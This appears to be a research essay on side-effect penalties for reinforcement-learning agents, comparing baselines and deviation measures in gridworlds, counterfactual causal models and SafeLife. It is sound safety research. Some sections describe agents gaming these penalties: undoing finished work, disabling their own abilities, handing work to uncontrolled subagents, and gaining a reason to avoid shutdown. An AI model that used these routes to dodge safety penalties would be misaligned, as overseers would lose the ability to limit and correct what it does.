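The initial inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, but on the vase belt it also gives it a reason to undo its work. In the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earns 50, once only, when it rescues the vase. Moving doesn't reduce its reward, and it has 20 steps in each episode, so it does best to collect the 50 and then put the vase back.

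Lowering β does not help, because once the agent has its reward of 50, even a tiny penalty per step gives it a reason to get rid of the vase. Raising β far enough would stop the agent from rescuing the vase at all, which is no better.

According to Krakovna, offsetting an effect is bad when the effect is part of the objective and good when it is only a means to the objective. Opening the door is a means of getting to the store, while keeping the vase intact is the goal of the rescue. Comparing states does not distinguish the two cases, so that information has to come from the task reward.

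Her first remedy is to reward the agent for every step in which the task stays done instead of only once. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections.

A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other side effects. Suppose the agent receives a reward of w for each step that the rescued vase is intact, and a penalty of β per step because the vase would otherwise have broken. It leaves the vase alone if w exceeds β. Now suppose that keeping the vase safe means leaving a second vase broken, which adds another penalty of β per step. The agent still keeps the first vase safe if w exceeds 2β. A designer who wants to protect both vases has to set w between β and 2β, but in a real room would not know these limits.

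Lindner and colleagues also point out that many tasks have no state that marks completion and instead give rewards along the way. An agent that keeps collecting reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. With w at 1.5β, it gains 0.5β from each extra step, whereas under the one-off reward it lost β for each extra step beside the rescued vase. They conclude that offsetting is still unsolved and needs a new baseline.

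Krakovna's second remedy partly answers that call, for cases where the designer cannot write such a reward. It restarts the baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward, so the agent is compared with a world in which it has done nothing since its last reward. (Flo's summary of the post first described the baseline as the last rewarded state itself, which Krakovna corrected because that would be a starting-state baseline.) In the belt example, the baseline restarts as soon as the vase is off the belt. Doing nothing from then on leaves the vase where it is, so the agent has nothing to offset. In the store example, the agent earns no reward until it arrives, so the door is still closed in the baseline and the agent still has a reason to shut it.

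This works only if task rewards are sparse and include no shaping terms, which are small extra rewards for progress. If the agent got a small reward for stepping outside, the baseline would restart next to the open door, and the broken vase would again count as the default outcome. Krakovna adds that the method needs inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. Without them, an agent that reached the store before the wind picked up would receive no penalty for the vase.

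The restarting baseline also takes considerable computation, because the agent again has to keep track of a simulated world. That world now starts wherever the agent last earned a reward, so the agent can influence it. Apart from the single penalty at the restart, an agent that has broken something is penalized for it only until its next reward, which gives it a reason to earn that reward quickly.

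Naiff and Goel's compromise has the agent compare a plan lasting several steps with the same number of steps of inaction. This also handles the door example correctly if one window of steps covers both opening and closing the door. If a new window starts while the agent is standing outside the open door, the compromise fails in the same way as the stepwise baseline.

### The gridworld comparison

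The main experimental evidence on baselines comes from a comparison Krakovna and colleagues published in 2018 and revised in 2019. They combined three baselines with three deviation measures: relative reachability, attainable utility, and unreachability (the difficulty of returning to the baseline state). They tested most measures with and without discounting, and used either the truncated or the absolute difference for the two value-based measures, relative reachability and attainable utility.

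The agents were tabular Q-learners. Their exploration fell steadily from fully random to none over 9,000 episodes, and they then ran for 1,000 more without exploring. For each penalty in each environment, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. They averaged results over 20 random seeds. They used a perfect model of the environment to compute the outcome of doing nothing.

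Three of their environments are relevant to the choice of baseline. In Sushi, the agent can reach its goal equally fast with or without taking a dish off the belt. Vase is the rescue described above. In Box, a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box permanently into a corner. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the side, where it can still move it. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box.

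The table lists the environments in which each combination led to the undesired behaviour.

| Deviation measure | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Box | Vase, Box | Box |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Box | Box | Box |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted and truncated | Sushi | none | none |
| Relative reachability, other versions | Sushi | Vase | none |
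| Attainable utility, truncated | Sushi | Vase in some runs | none |
| Attainable utility, absolute | Sushi | Vase | none |

Unreachability fails in Box with every baseline because it gives both routes the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter one. It passes in Sushi with the starting-state baseline only because the moving belt makes the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and has no influence. Krakovna and colleagues think the mixed result for truncated attainable utility is probably due to a failure to converge.

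The stepwise baseline passes every test with either of the two better measures. The initial inaction baseline does so only with undiscounted, truncated relative reachability, which does not penalize reversible changes.

This evidence is limited by what the environments contain. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0 in Box, 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, so only Box has a side effect that the unpenalized agent reliably causes. The other two mainly test whether the penalty introduces bad behaviour of its own. In all three, the agent's task never sets off damage that the agent could still stop, so the stepwise baseline's lack of failures is no evidence about the door example. Krakovna and colleagues evidently came to think this omission important, because they recommended initial inaction in their 2020 paper on the basis of that example.

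The tuning of β also makes every penalty in the table look better than it is, because Krakovna and colleagues chose β using a performance score that included safety and was hidden from the agents. A designer who had such a score could use it as the reward instead of adding a penalty.

### When doing nothing is a crash

All of these gridworlds have a harmless no-op. The 2018 paper describes a case without one, in which a car is driving along a winding road and doing nothing at any point would send it off the road. The stepwise baseline then compares each action with a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it receives no penalty, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

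The absolute difference may even give the agent an incentive to cause damage, as a small calculation with γ again at 0.9 illustrates. Suppose the deviation measure records whether the car is intact and whether the coffee is in its cup, and a crash ruins both. If the agent steers carefully, both are intact now but ruined at the next step of the inaction rollout, so each has a rollout value of 0.1. In the baseline rollout, each has a value of 0. Under the absolute difference, the penalty for careful steering is therefore 0.2β per step. If the agent steers but spills the coffee, the penalty in that step is only 0.1β, because the coffee's value is then 0, as in the baseline. The truncated difference gives no penalty in either case.

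The penalty for steering also recurs at every bend. A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a forum post from a series about ways to get around these penalties, calls this a general problem with inaction rollouts that needs fixing. An initial inaction baseline avoids the problem if the car began the episode parked. But, as Lindner and colleagues point out, it does not help an agent that takes over from a human driver at speed, because the baseline car then crashes within seconds and stays crashed.

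The obvious fix is a better baseline policy. The stepwise comparison can use one without losing the Markov property if the policy is fixed and depends only on the current state. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" but doubt that anyone can define this independently of the task. Lindner and colleagues consider a policy that experts know to be safe, but designing one takes time and is not always feasible. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner proposes training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens. At each step, *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes harm relative to a reference action, which the designer can fix in advance or take from a baseline policy. In medicine, one of its examples, a less invasive treatment is often a more sensible reference than no treatment.

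A good enough baseline policy would also solve the red-light problem, because if the baseline stops for pedestrians, running the light is a deviation from it. But such a baseline represents what should happen. Krakovna told adamShimi that the baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, since specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment. On a winding road, that input may be unavoidable.

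### An agent that limits itself

The examples so far assume that the agent does not change the comparison. An ability-based measure such as attainable utility lets the agent change it, because the measure scores what the agent could do if it tried. Armstrong argued in 2020 that these penalties are time-inconsistent, meaning that an agent would accept a loss now to restrict its own choices later.

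Suppose an agent walking down a corridor to a blue button passes a red button on the way, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for pressing the red button for the first time. The agent starts seven steps from the red button, comes within one step of it, and finishes seven steps away on the other side. With γ at 0.9, the auxiliary value is 0.9⁷, or 0.48, at the start and 0.9 at the closest point. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty for each step is β times the absolute difference between the auxiliary values at the agent's new and previous positions. The penalties add up to 0.42β on the approach and another 0.42β on the retreat, for a total of 0.84β.

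Now let the agent permanently disable its own ability to press the red button before it sets off, at no cost in time. The auxiliary value drops from 0.48 to 0, so the agent pays 0.48β once. After that the value is 0 wherever it goes, and every step is free. The agent has saved more than a third of β by giving up something it never intended to do. (These totals leave the charges undiscounted. With discounting they are 0.50β and 0.48β, so the lock still pays, but only just.)

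Stuart_Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, considers whether the inconsistency arises because the stepwise baseline resets at every step or because the penalty contains a maximum over the agent's own actions. The maximum turns out to be the cause. If the penalty depended only on facts about the world, such as whether a vase is whole, it would be an ordinary reward, and disabling a button-pressing hand would change nothing.

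The problem therefore affects other baselines too, as Turner agreed in reply to Armstrong. Under initial inaction, the baseline agent stays seven steps from the red button. The walking agent is penalized at every moment for being closer, which adds up to 2.27β over the trip under the absolute difference. Permanently disabling the hand would now be a bad idea, because it would incur a penalty of 0.48β at every step. But a device that always made the agent take seven steps to press the button would reduce the penalty to zero. Turner added that such a restriction is sometimes welcome, because an agent might "pay" by gaining power only in some narrow and specialized form.

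The truncated difference largely removes the agent's incentive to limit itself. With the initial inaction baseline, it penalizes the agent only for falling below the baseline's abilities. The agent can't raise any ability by limiting itself, so it can't lower the penalty that way. With the stepwise baseline, the agent can still reduce its total penalty by limiting itself. It is penalized 0.42β each time it retreats from the red button, so if it has to pass the button twice, it does better to disable its hand.

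Rohin Shah, the researcher behind the Alignment Newsletter, asked why the agent in Armstrong's example is time-inconsistent, since attainable utility preservation gives a Markov reward and an agent with a Markov reward is normally time-consistent. His explanation was that the example leaves the restriction out of the model of the environment but lets it affect the penalty. If the state recorded whether the agent's hand works, the reward would be Markov again and the inconsistency would disappear. But the reward would then depend on whether the hand works, which is not what the designer wanted.

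Armstrong accepts that saying the agent restricts its future self is nearly equivalent to saying it puts its future self in a state where some actions have no effect. The agent's behaviour is identical under both descriptions. Adding the missing variable repaired the belt penalty, but here it only lets Q-learning find the self-disabling policy more reliably.

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests calculating the penalty as if the agent had never restricted itself. This would work for a software restriction that the designer can recognize. It is harder with an agent that breaks its own legs, since the penalty would have to be based on what the agent could do with a body it no longer has.

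### Leaving the work to a subagent

An agent can also avoid the penalty by building a subagent to act for it. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* shows how this defeats the plain stepwise baseline. Once the subagent is running, the agent takes the no-op forever. In a deterministic environment, the actual state then always equals the baseline state, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does.

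Suppose the fastest way to do a task breaks three vases, and the deviation measure adds up the losses. An agent that breaks them itself receives a penalty of 3β. If it first builds a subagent from spare parts, harming nothing, and then stands still while the subagent breaks the vases, it receives no penalty. Under the initial inaction baseline, however, the three broken vases count as deviations no matter who broke them, so using a subagent doesn't reduce the penalty.

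Inaction rollouts close most of this gap, as a commenter on the post argued. Because the agent stands still in the rollout, the rollout includes everything the subagent will do. If the vases break one, two and three steps after the agent switches the subagent on, the penalty for switching it on is (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729)β, or about 2.44β. The commenter added that a designer can choose auxiliary rewards that some action of the subagent is bound to affect, such as a reward for reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed.

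In a comment on that post, Stuart_Armstrong replied that a penalty for creating the subagent works only if it is larger than the penalty the agent would incur by doing the job itself. All later penalties are zero, and the agent can design the subagent with great precision, so building it may well be the lowest-penalty way to get anything useful done.

The winding road shows how this could happen. Under the absolute difference, an agent that steers the car itself receives a penalty of 0.1β per step for keeping the car intact. If it switches on an automatic driver, the car never crashes in the rollout but is wrecked in the baseline, and the agent receives a single penalty of β. On any trip longer than ten steps, using the automatic driver gives a smaller total penalty. A competent driver does no harm, but switching it on would reduce the penalty by just as much if the designer had badly wanted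 the penalty to apply to whoever was driving.

Naiff and Goel summarize Armstrong as concluding that building a subagent lets an agent avoid an ability-based penalty on gaining abilities, but not one on losing them. The measure counts only what the agent itself could do, which leaves out the powers of a subagent it doesn't control. If the agent could still give the subagent orders, those powers would count as its own. The agent therefore has to give up control of the subagent to avoid the penalty, which is a worrying property in a safety measure. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, so it is much less vulnerable to this workaround than attainable utility, which people chose partly to stop agents from gaining power.

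The restarting baseline has the same weakness as the stepwise one. If the agent builds a subagent and then collects a task reward, the new baseline world already contains the subagent, so the agent matches that world exactly by doing nothing from then on.

These constructions are theoretical, and they assume an agent that can design and build another agent. They matter most for the capable systems that low-impact penalties were originally meant for, and much less for a cleaning robot.

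### Results by formulation

The table applies the examples to the main formulations. Its last column assumes an ability-based deviation measure. The table leaves out the single sampled baseline state, which already fails on the belt example.

| Formulation | Leaves the sushi alone | Gives a reason to close the door | Leaves the rescued vase alone | Charges for spilled coffee on the winding road | Offers no gain from self-limits or subagents |
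|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with the truncated difference |
| Initial inaction | Yes | Yes | Only if the rescue counts as no loss | If the car began parked | Only with the truncated difference |
| Initial inaction, task rewarded at every step | Yes | Yes | If the reward exceeds the charge | If the car began parked | Only with the truncated difference |
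| Initial inaction, restarted at each task reward | Yes | If no reward comes before the store | Yes | If the car was parked at the last restart | No |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Attainable utility, single step | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

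## Which baseline outcome counts when the environment is random

The baseline policy leads to a single outcome in a deterministic environment but can lead to many in a random one, so the designer has to decide which of them to compare with the real world. That decision can determine whether the agent has a reason to interfere.

### A visitor who sometimes breaks the vase

In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent in a room with a vase. The agent's baseline policy is to stay where it is. A person walks in and, 10% of the time, knocks the vase over. The agent should not interfere when the person is going to knock the vase over, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90% of cases. Krakovna and colleagues therefore want to compare what actually happens in the room with what would have happened under the baseline policy, given the same chance events.

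The published algorithm simulates the baseline world with separate random draws, so the simulated visitor may stumble when the real one does not. Suppose the agent is penalized once, after the visit, and the deviation measure compares only whether the vase is intact in each world. If the agent does nothing, exactly one of the two vases is broken with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If it blocks the visitor, the real vase always survives and the simulated one breaks 10% of the time. The table gives the expected penalties in units of β.

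| Behaviour | Separate draws, absolute | Separate draws, truncated | Shared draws, absolute | Shared draws, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent blocks the visitor | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| The agent breaks the vase | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With separate draws, blocking the visitor gets a lower penalty than doing nothing under either difference. The gridworlds in the 2020 paper have no chance events, so the experiments could not show this.

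Averaging over many baseline runs does not help. An untouched vase has an average value of 0.9. If the agent does nothing, the real vase differs from that average by 0.1 in 90% of visits and by 0.9 in the rest, so the average difference is again 0.18. The other figures for separate draws also stay the same, because the vase has only two possible conditions. With more conditions, the average can be worse. Suppose the visitor carries a box of two vases and drops it half the time, breaking both. The average number of surviving vases is one, so an agent that always breaks exactly one vase incurs no penalty, while an agent that does nothing is penalized β every time.

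With shared random draws, an agent that does nothing is in the baseline state in every run, so the proof that rules out interference in deterministic environments applies to each run separately. Krakovna and colleagues therefore suggest defining interference by whether the baseline policy is optimal given the environment's random seed. They add that it is unclear how to implement this outside a simulator.

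The future task method also needs shared random draws when it simulates two agents pursuing each future task. Suppose both start from the same state, and the goal takes either one step or ten with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, the task is worth 0.62 to one agent alone. If the two agents' draws are independent, the slower one takes ten steps three times out of four, and the value falls to 0.49. An agent could raise it back to 0.62 by ensuring that its own route always takes one step, so the method again rewards departing from the baseline.

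### Letting the agent watch a separate run

An agent generally needs to see the baseline state to optimize a penalty that depends on it. But if the baseline run uses separate random draws, seeing its state lets the agent behave worse. Under the absolute difference, the agent can get a penalty of zero by blocking the visitor when the simulated vase is intact and breaking the real vase when the simulated one is broken. If the simulated result comes too late to choose between these, the agent can block every visitor and then smash the vase whenever the simulated one breaks.

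Vases still break on 10% of visits, just as they would have under inaction, but the agent itself now causes every break. Neither checking the breakage rate alone nor penalizing the distance between outcome distributions would detect this.

Hiding the run from the agent stops the copying, but the agent still faces a penalty of 0.18 for doing nothing and 0.10 for blocking. Truncation does not solve the problem either, because it removes the penalty for blocking and lets the agent break a vase without penalty whenever the simulated visitor breaks one. With shared draws, the agent escapes the penalty only for vases the real visitor would have broken anyway.

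### Structural causal models

A structural causal model gives a precise meaning to "the same chance events". It separates a random process into deterministic rules and outside noise. For a decision process, Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use a form equivalent to

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, Uₜ)

where the noise Uₜ contains all the luck of that step and does not depend on the agent's action. The baseline world follows the same rule with the same noise, s′ₜ₊₁ = f(s′ₜ, a′ₜ, Uₜ), where a′ₜ is the baseline policy's action. The pair of worlds then moves with probability

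P(z, z′ | s, s′, a) = Pr[ f(s, a, U) = z and f(s′, a′, U) = z′ ]

This replaces the product of two separate probabilities in the earlier construction. Each world on its own behaves as before. If the noise is independent from one step to the next, the pair is still Markov, and Q-learning still works.

When nobody can observe the noise U, Oberst and Sontag infer which values of U are consistent with the observed outcome, change the action, and run the rule again with those values. They wanted to find out, for instance, whether a patient who died would have lived under a different treatment policy.

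In the visitor example, the rule f does not affect the expected penalties. The same state, action and noise always give the same outcome, so the penalty for doing nothing is 0 under every f. Blocking the visitor makes the real outcome certain, and the baseline vase breaks with probability 0.1, so the expected penalty for blocking is 0.10 under every f. An agent outside a simulator could therefore calculate the right expected penalties from the 10% figure alone. The harder cases are those in which the agent departs from the baseline and both the real and baseline outcomes remain uncertain.

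### What transition probabilities leave open

Suppose the agent's task is to vacuum the hall during the visit. The visitor breaks the vase with probability 0.1 if the agent vacuums, and also with probability 0.1 if it stands still. Let U be a random number between 0 and 1. Here are two rules that both fit these facts:

- The vase breaks if U is below 0.1, whatever the agent does.
- The vase breaks if U is below 0.1 when the agent stands still, and if U is above 0.9 when it vacuums.

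Under the first rule, vacuuming never changes what happens to the vase. Under the second, the noise startles some visitors into breaking a vase that would have survived and alerts others who would otherwise have broken it, so the outcomes differ on 20% of visits. If c is the probability that the vase breaks both with and without vacuuming, the outcomes differ with probability 0.2 − 2c. Since c can be anything from 0 to 0.1, other rules give every figure between 0 and 20%.

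Experiments cannot distinguish these rules, because each visit happens only once, with the vacuum either on or off. Oberst and Sontag note more generally that even a fully specified Markov decision process is compatible with several causal models that differ on what would have happened.

The disagreement affects the agent's incentives. Under the absolute difference, the agent's penalty is 0.10β if it locks the visitor out and then vacuums, and between 0 and 0.2β if it lets the visitor in and vacuums. Locking the door gets the smaller penalty whenever c is below 0.05, so whether the penalty encourages interference depends on c, which nobody can measure.

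### The Gumbel-max assumption

Oberst and Sontag propose choosing a rule that gives intuitively reasonable answers. Their example of a rule that can fail to do so compares two actions. The first leads to outcomes 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. For each action, the rule places the outcomes end to end along a line, with lengths equal to their probabilities, and the same random point picks the outcome for both actions. If the first action led to outcome 2, the second would have led to outcome 3. If the last two outcomes were listed in the opposite order, the second action would have led to outcome 4 instead. Outcome 3 is an odd answer because it is less likely under the second action than under the first, while outcome 2 is equally likely under both.

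They exclude such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability. The outcome can change from i to j only if switching actions multiplies the probability of j by more than it multiplies the probability of i. The Gumbel-max rule meets this condition. It draws a random number gⱼ for each outcome from a particular bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and selects the outcome with the largest value of

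log pⱼ + gⱼ

Each outcome then occurs with its correct probability pⱼ. To find out what would have happened under another action, one keeps the numbers gⱼ and changes only the probabilities.

If the designer applies this rule to the vase alone, vacuuming incurs no penalty because it leaves both probabilities unchanged. If vacuuming raised the chance of breakage from 0.1 to 0.2, the expected penalty would be 0.1β, while other rules could make it as high as 0.3β. With two possible outcomes, counterfactual stability always makes the expected penalty as small as the probabilities permit.

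Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot support the assumption. Counterfactual stability also does not single out the Gumbel-max rule. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) cites later work that found other rules with the same property. In *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021), Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues suggest choosing a rule by a practical criterion, such as how little the estimated effect of an action varies. This criterion makes estimation easier but provides no evidence about how visitors behave. In the vacuuming example, it would again select the most lenient rule, because the variance of the difference between the two vases equals the probability that they differ.

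The rule can also leave the two worlds unconnected. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* that it normally assigns one random number to each complete next state. If the real and baseline worlds have no possible next states in common, what happened in one gives no information about the other, so the baseline world follows its ordinary transition probabilities.

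This is a serious problem for side-effect penalties, because a complete state usually includes the agent's position. While the agent vacuums the hall, every possible next state has it in the hall, whereas every next state in the baseline world has it in the room. The two vases then break independently, and the penalty is 0.18β for vacuuming, compared with 0.10β for locking the visitor out first. The agent therefore has an incentive to interfere again once it has moved.

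Kazemi and colleagues keep the worlds connected by removing actions that lead too far from the observed path. They could discard actions because they were searching for better action sequences, but a designer with a fixed baseline policy cannot. Giving the vase its own noise, separate from the agent's position, fixes the example. The designer then has to divide the state into variables, though, and decide which chance events affect each one.

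### Bounding the answer

Instead of assuming a rule, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the range of answers that all compatible rules allow. Suppose the observed outcome had probability p, and the baseline outcome in question has probability q. If the two worlds have no possible next states in common, the probability of the baseline outcome, given what happened, lies between

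max( 0, (q − (1 − p)) / p ) and min( 1, q/p )

When the agent vacuums, p and q are both 0.1. If the real vase broke, the baseline vase may have broken with any probability from 0 to 1. If the real vase survived, the range is 0 to 0.11. Weighting the upper limits by 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.2, the same maximum as before.

When the worlds do share possible next states, Lally and colleagues narrow the range with two assumptions. The first is counterfactual stability, and the second is that an outcome that was possible but didn't happen should not become more likely in the other world. The Gumbel-max rule can violate the second assumption. In their example, it raises the probability of such an outcome from 0.6 to 0.65.

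The assumptions narrow the ranges only slightly. In a gridworld with little randomness, the average width was 0.08 with both assumptions and 0.10 with neither. In a more random version, it was 0.55 with both and 0.65 with neither. Lally and colleagues then compared policies chosen for the worst compatible rule with policies that trusted the Gumbel-max rule. In the more random gridworld, the average worst-case value was −81 for the cautious policies and −230 for those that trusted Gumbel-max. The cautious policies optimize this measure, so they were bound to do well on it, but the size of the gap shows how much can depend on an untestable assumption.

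Those calculations require exact transition probabilities. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), the same three researchers estimate the probabilities from recorded runs and widen the ranges to allow for error. The table shows the method's average limits over 100 observed paths for a policy with a true value of 333.

| Knowledge of the transition probabilities | Lower limit | Upper limit |
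|---|---|---|
| Estimated from 10,000 runs | 183 | 398 |
| Estimated from 100,000 runs | 228 | 392 |
| Estimated from 1,000,000 runs | 241 | 389 |
| Exact | 249 | 387 |

More data moves the limits toward those in the last row, but not past them. The remaining gap of 138 comes entirely from not knowing the causal rule.

Using either end of the range as the penalty causes problems. The upper limit rewards interference, even though it seems cautious, because the penalty is 0.2β for vacuuming but 0.10β for locking the visitor out first. The lower limit avoids that, but it can leave real harm unpenalized. In the earlier medical example, half of untreated patients recover, and a treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. From the recovery rates alone, the share of patients killed who would otherwise have lived could be anything from 0 to 20%, so the penalty at the lower limit is zero.

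### When a saved random seed is enough

In a simulator, the designer can choose the rule and rerun the same noise. Starting the real and baseline runs from the same random seed gives both the same sequence of random numbers. But once one run uses a number that the other does not, the two runs can use all the later numbers for different purposes, as *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) explains.

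Suppose the simulator draws a random number to decide whether the vacuum cleaner's wheels slip. The baseline agent stands still and doesn't need this draw, so the visitor in the baseline run gets the number that the wheels used in the real run. From then on, the visitor's random numbers no longer match across the two runs, even though the runs share a seed, and the penalty of 0.18β returns.

Klein and colleagues solved this in the disease simulator Starsim. Each type of decision has its own stream of random numbers, every stream moves to a fixed position at each time step, and each simulated person has a permanent place in the list of draws. For some applications, this design cut the number of simulations needed for a given precision more than tenfold.

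Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, recommend computing each draw directly from the seed and a label for the event, such as "this visitor passes the vase", so that extra draws elsewhere do not affect it. They also describe a way to check alignment by adding a step that uses random numbers but changes nothing else in the model, such as giving people a placebo vaccine. If the results change, the runs are misaligned, but unchanged results do not prove alignment.

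The modeller must judge which events count as the same when choosing labels. Suppose the agent delays the visitor by one step. If the label includes the time, the visitor gets a new draw and the expected charge is 0.18β. If the label includes only the visitor and the vase, the draw is the same and the charge is zero once the visitor has passed. Buffalo and colleagues give a similar case from a clinic, where a different nurse sees a patient at the same appointment. The patient's random draw could be tied to the appointment or to that particular pair of nurse and patient. They argue that no program can make this choice for the modeller.

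A saved seed therefore determines which baseline outcome counts if the simulator gives corresponding events in the actual and baseline runs the same random draws, and the designer accepts the simulator's rule for doing so as the definition of what would have happened. Outside a simulator, the agent can do something similar for chance events that it can observe but not influence. If a gust of wind blows through the house, the agent can assume that the same gust would have come if the agent had stood still.

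We have no such record for people. Buffalo and colleagues note that even a randomized trial reveals only average effects, because each person receives only one of the possible treatments. Thousands of visits with the vacuum randomly on or off could confirm that the vase breaks 10% of the time in both cases, but not whether a particular visitor would have broken it had the vacuum been off.

Attainable utility preservation avoids choosing a baseline outcome because it compares averages. Suppose an auxiliary reward is 1 if the vase is intact after the visit, and the agent is at the last moment when it can still stop the visitor. Waiting and vacuuming both have a value of 0.9, so neither incurs a penalty. Blocking the visitor has a value of 1, so it incurs a penalty of 0.1 before scaling. These penalties require no causal model and give the agent no reason to interfere. However, as with the two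 medical treatments, they miss any harm that leaves the averages unchanged.

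## What has been trained and what it cost to compute

Researchers have trained agents with only some of these penalties, mostly in small gridworlds. In those experiments, the baseline took little computation because it only required working out what happens when the agent does nothing. Most of the computation went into the deviation measure.

### Future tasks in five gridworlds

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with the future task method in five gridworlds. In their version of Sushi, taking the dish off the belt lengthens the agent's route, so an agent does it only if its auxiliary reward favours interference. Box works as it did in 2018. In Vase, the vase now stands on the shortest path to the goal instead of needing rescue from the belt, and the agent can walk around the vase. Soko-coin-2 and Soko-coin-3 adapt the puzzle game Sokoban and contain two or three boxes and the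 same number of coins. The agent earns 1 for each coin, and it reaches the coins sooner if it pushes the boxes into places where they get permanently stuck.

One version of the agent computed the values of future tasks exactly. The other used a universal value function approximator, a neural network that takes a state and a goal and estimates the value of heading for that goal. Half of the network turns the state into five numbers, and the other half does the same for the goal. The network then takes the dot product of the two lists and maps it into the range from 0 to 1. At each step, the network trained on 10 goals from a store of 100 states that the agent had visited.

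Both versions estimated the auxiliary reward from a sample of 10 future tasks and the baseline from the agent's experience of doing nothing. The researchers set β to the highest value at which the agent still collected its full task reward, or 90% of it for the neural version. A designer could choose β the same way, because this method doesn't require the hidden safety score used for tuning in the 2018 comparison.

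The table shows interference per episode in Sushi and side effects per episode elsewhere, averaged over the last 1,000 episodes.

| Reward added to the task reward | Vase | Box | Soko-coin-2 | Soko-coin-3 | Sushi (interference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory | 1 |
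| Future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory | 0 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, neural | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| Future tasks, baseline, neural | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 | 0.05 |

The exact agent with a baseline behaved perfectly in every environment where it could run. The neural agent was less reliable. Its advantage over the ordinary agent shrank as the environments grew, from 88% fewer side effects in Vase to 65% fewer in Soko-coin-3. The reward for being able to return to the start failed in every environment where the task itself was irreversible, because the agent lost that reward whatever it did.

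Only Sushi tests the baseline, because in the other four environments nothing moves unless the agent moves it. In those four, the neural-network results with and without a baseline are identical, including the error margins.

### Where the cost comes from

The exact method ran out of memory in Soko-coin-3 with or without a baseline, so the baseline did not cause the failure. In an environment of 1,000 states, a table of how reachable each state is from every other has 1,000,000 entries, while a record of where inaction leads from each state has only 1,000. The agent's own table also grows if it includes the baseline state, but only about twentyfold in a deterministic episode of 20 steps.

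Relative reachability has the same difficulty. Turner and colleagues point out that naively estimating all the reachabilities is quadratic in the number of states. Sampling 10 future tasks saves time but not necessarily memory, because if the agent draws a new sample at every step, it needs a value for every goal it might draw.

A network avoids the large table by using the same parameters for all goals. On the Soko-coin environments, the neural agent took 0.2 seconds per episode, or about five and a half hours for 100,000 training episodes. The drawback is the errors shown in the last two rows of the table.

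### How SafeLife scores side effects

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a harder test built from Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid and can add or remove live cells. It earns points for creating patterns in marked places or removing red cells, and then heads for an exit. Its reward does not depend on the green patterns, which are often fragile, so damage to them is a side effect. Some levels contain spawners, which create live cells at random.

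The score compares the level with one in which the agent never acted:

1. When the agent's episode ends after t steps, run a copy of the starting level for t steps without the agent's actions.
2. Run both worlds for 1,000 more steps and record every state.
3. For each location, calculate how often it holds a green cell in each record.
4. Measure the earth-mover distance between the two maps, which is the least work that turns one into the other. Shifting a cell a short way costs little, and adding or removing one costs 1.

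This is an initial inaction baseline with inaction rollouts, applied once, after the episode. Comparing averages over 1,000 states largely avoids penalizing the agent for chance differences between the worlds. An agent that changes nothing scores exactly zero in a level without spawners, but with spawners the random patterns still differ by about 10% of their average number of cells.

Wainwright and Eckersley considered full simulation suitable for scoring but not for training, partly because an agent trained on the score might learn only what the score measures, which would make the test unfair. Full simulation also takes a lot of computation. Scoring a 1,000-step episode takes 3,000 extra simulated steps. Applying the same comparison at every step would take about a million, because each real state needs its own 1,000-step continuation. Only 2,000 of these steps would simulate the baseline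 world, since a single long run supplies all its samples.

Training used a much simpler penalty for every cell that differs from its starting value. In static levels, this reduced side effects somewhat, but safety remained poor. The penalty did much worse in levels with spawners, because it gave the agent an incentive to destroy them so that they could not create new patterns. This is the interference expected from a starting-state baseline.

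### One auxiliary reward in place of many

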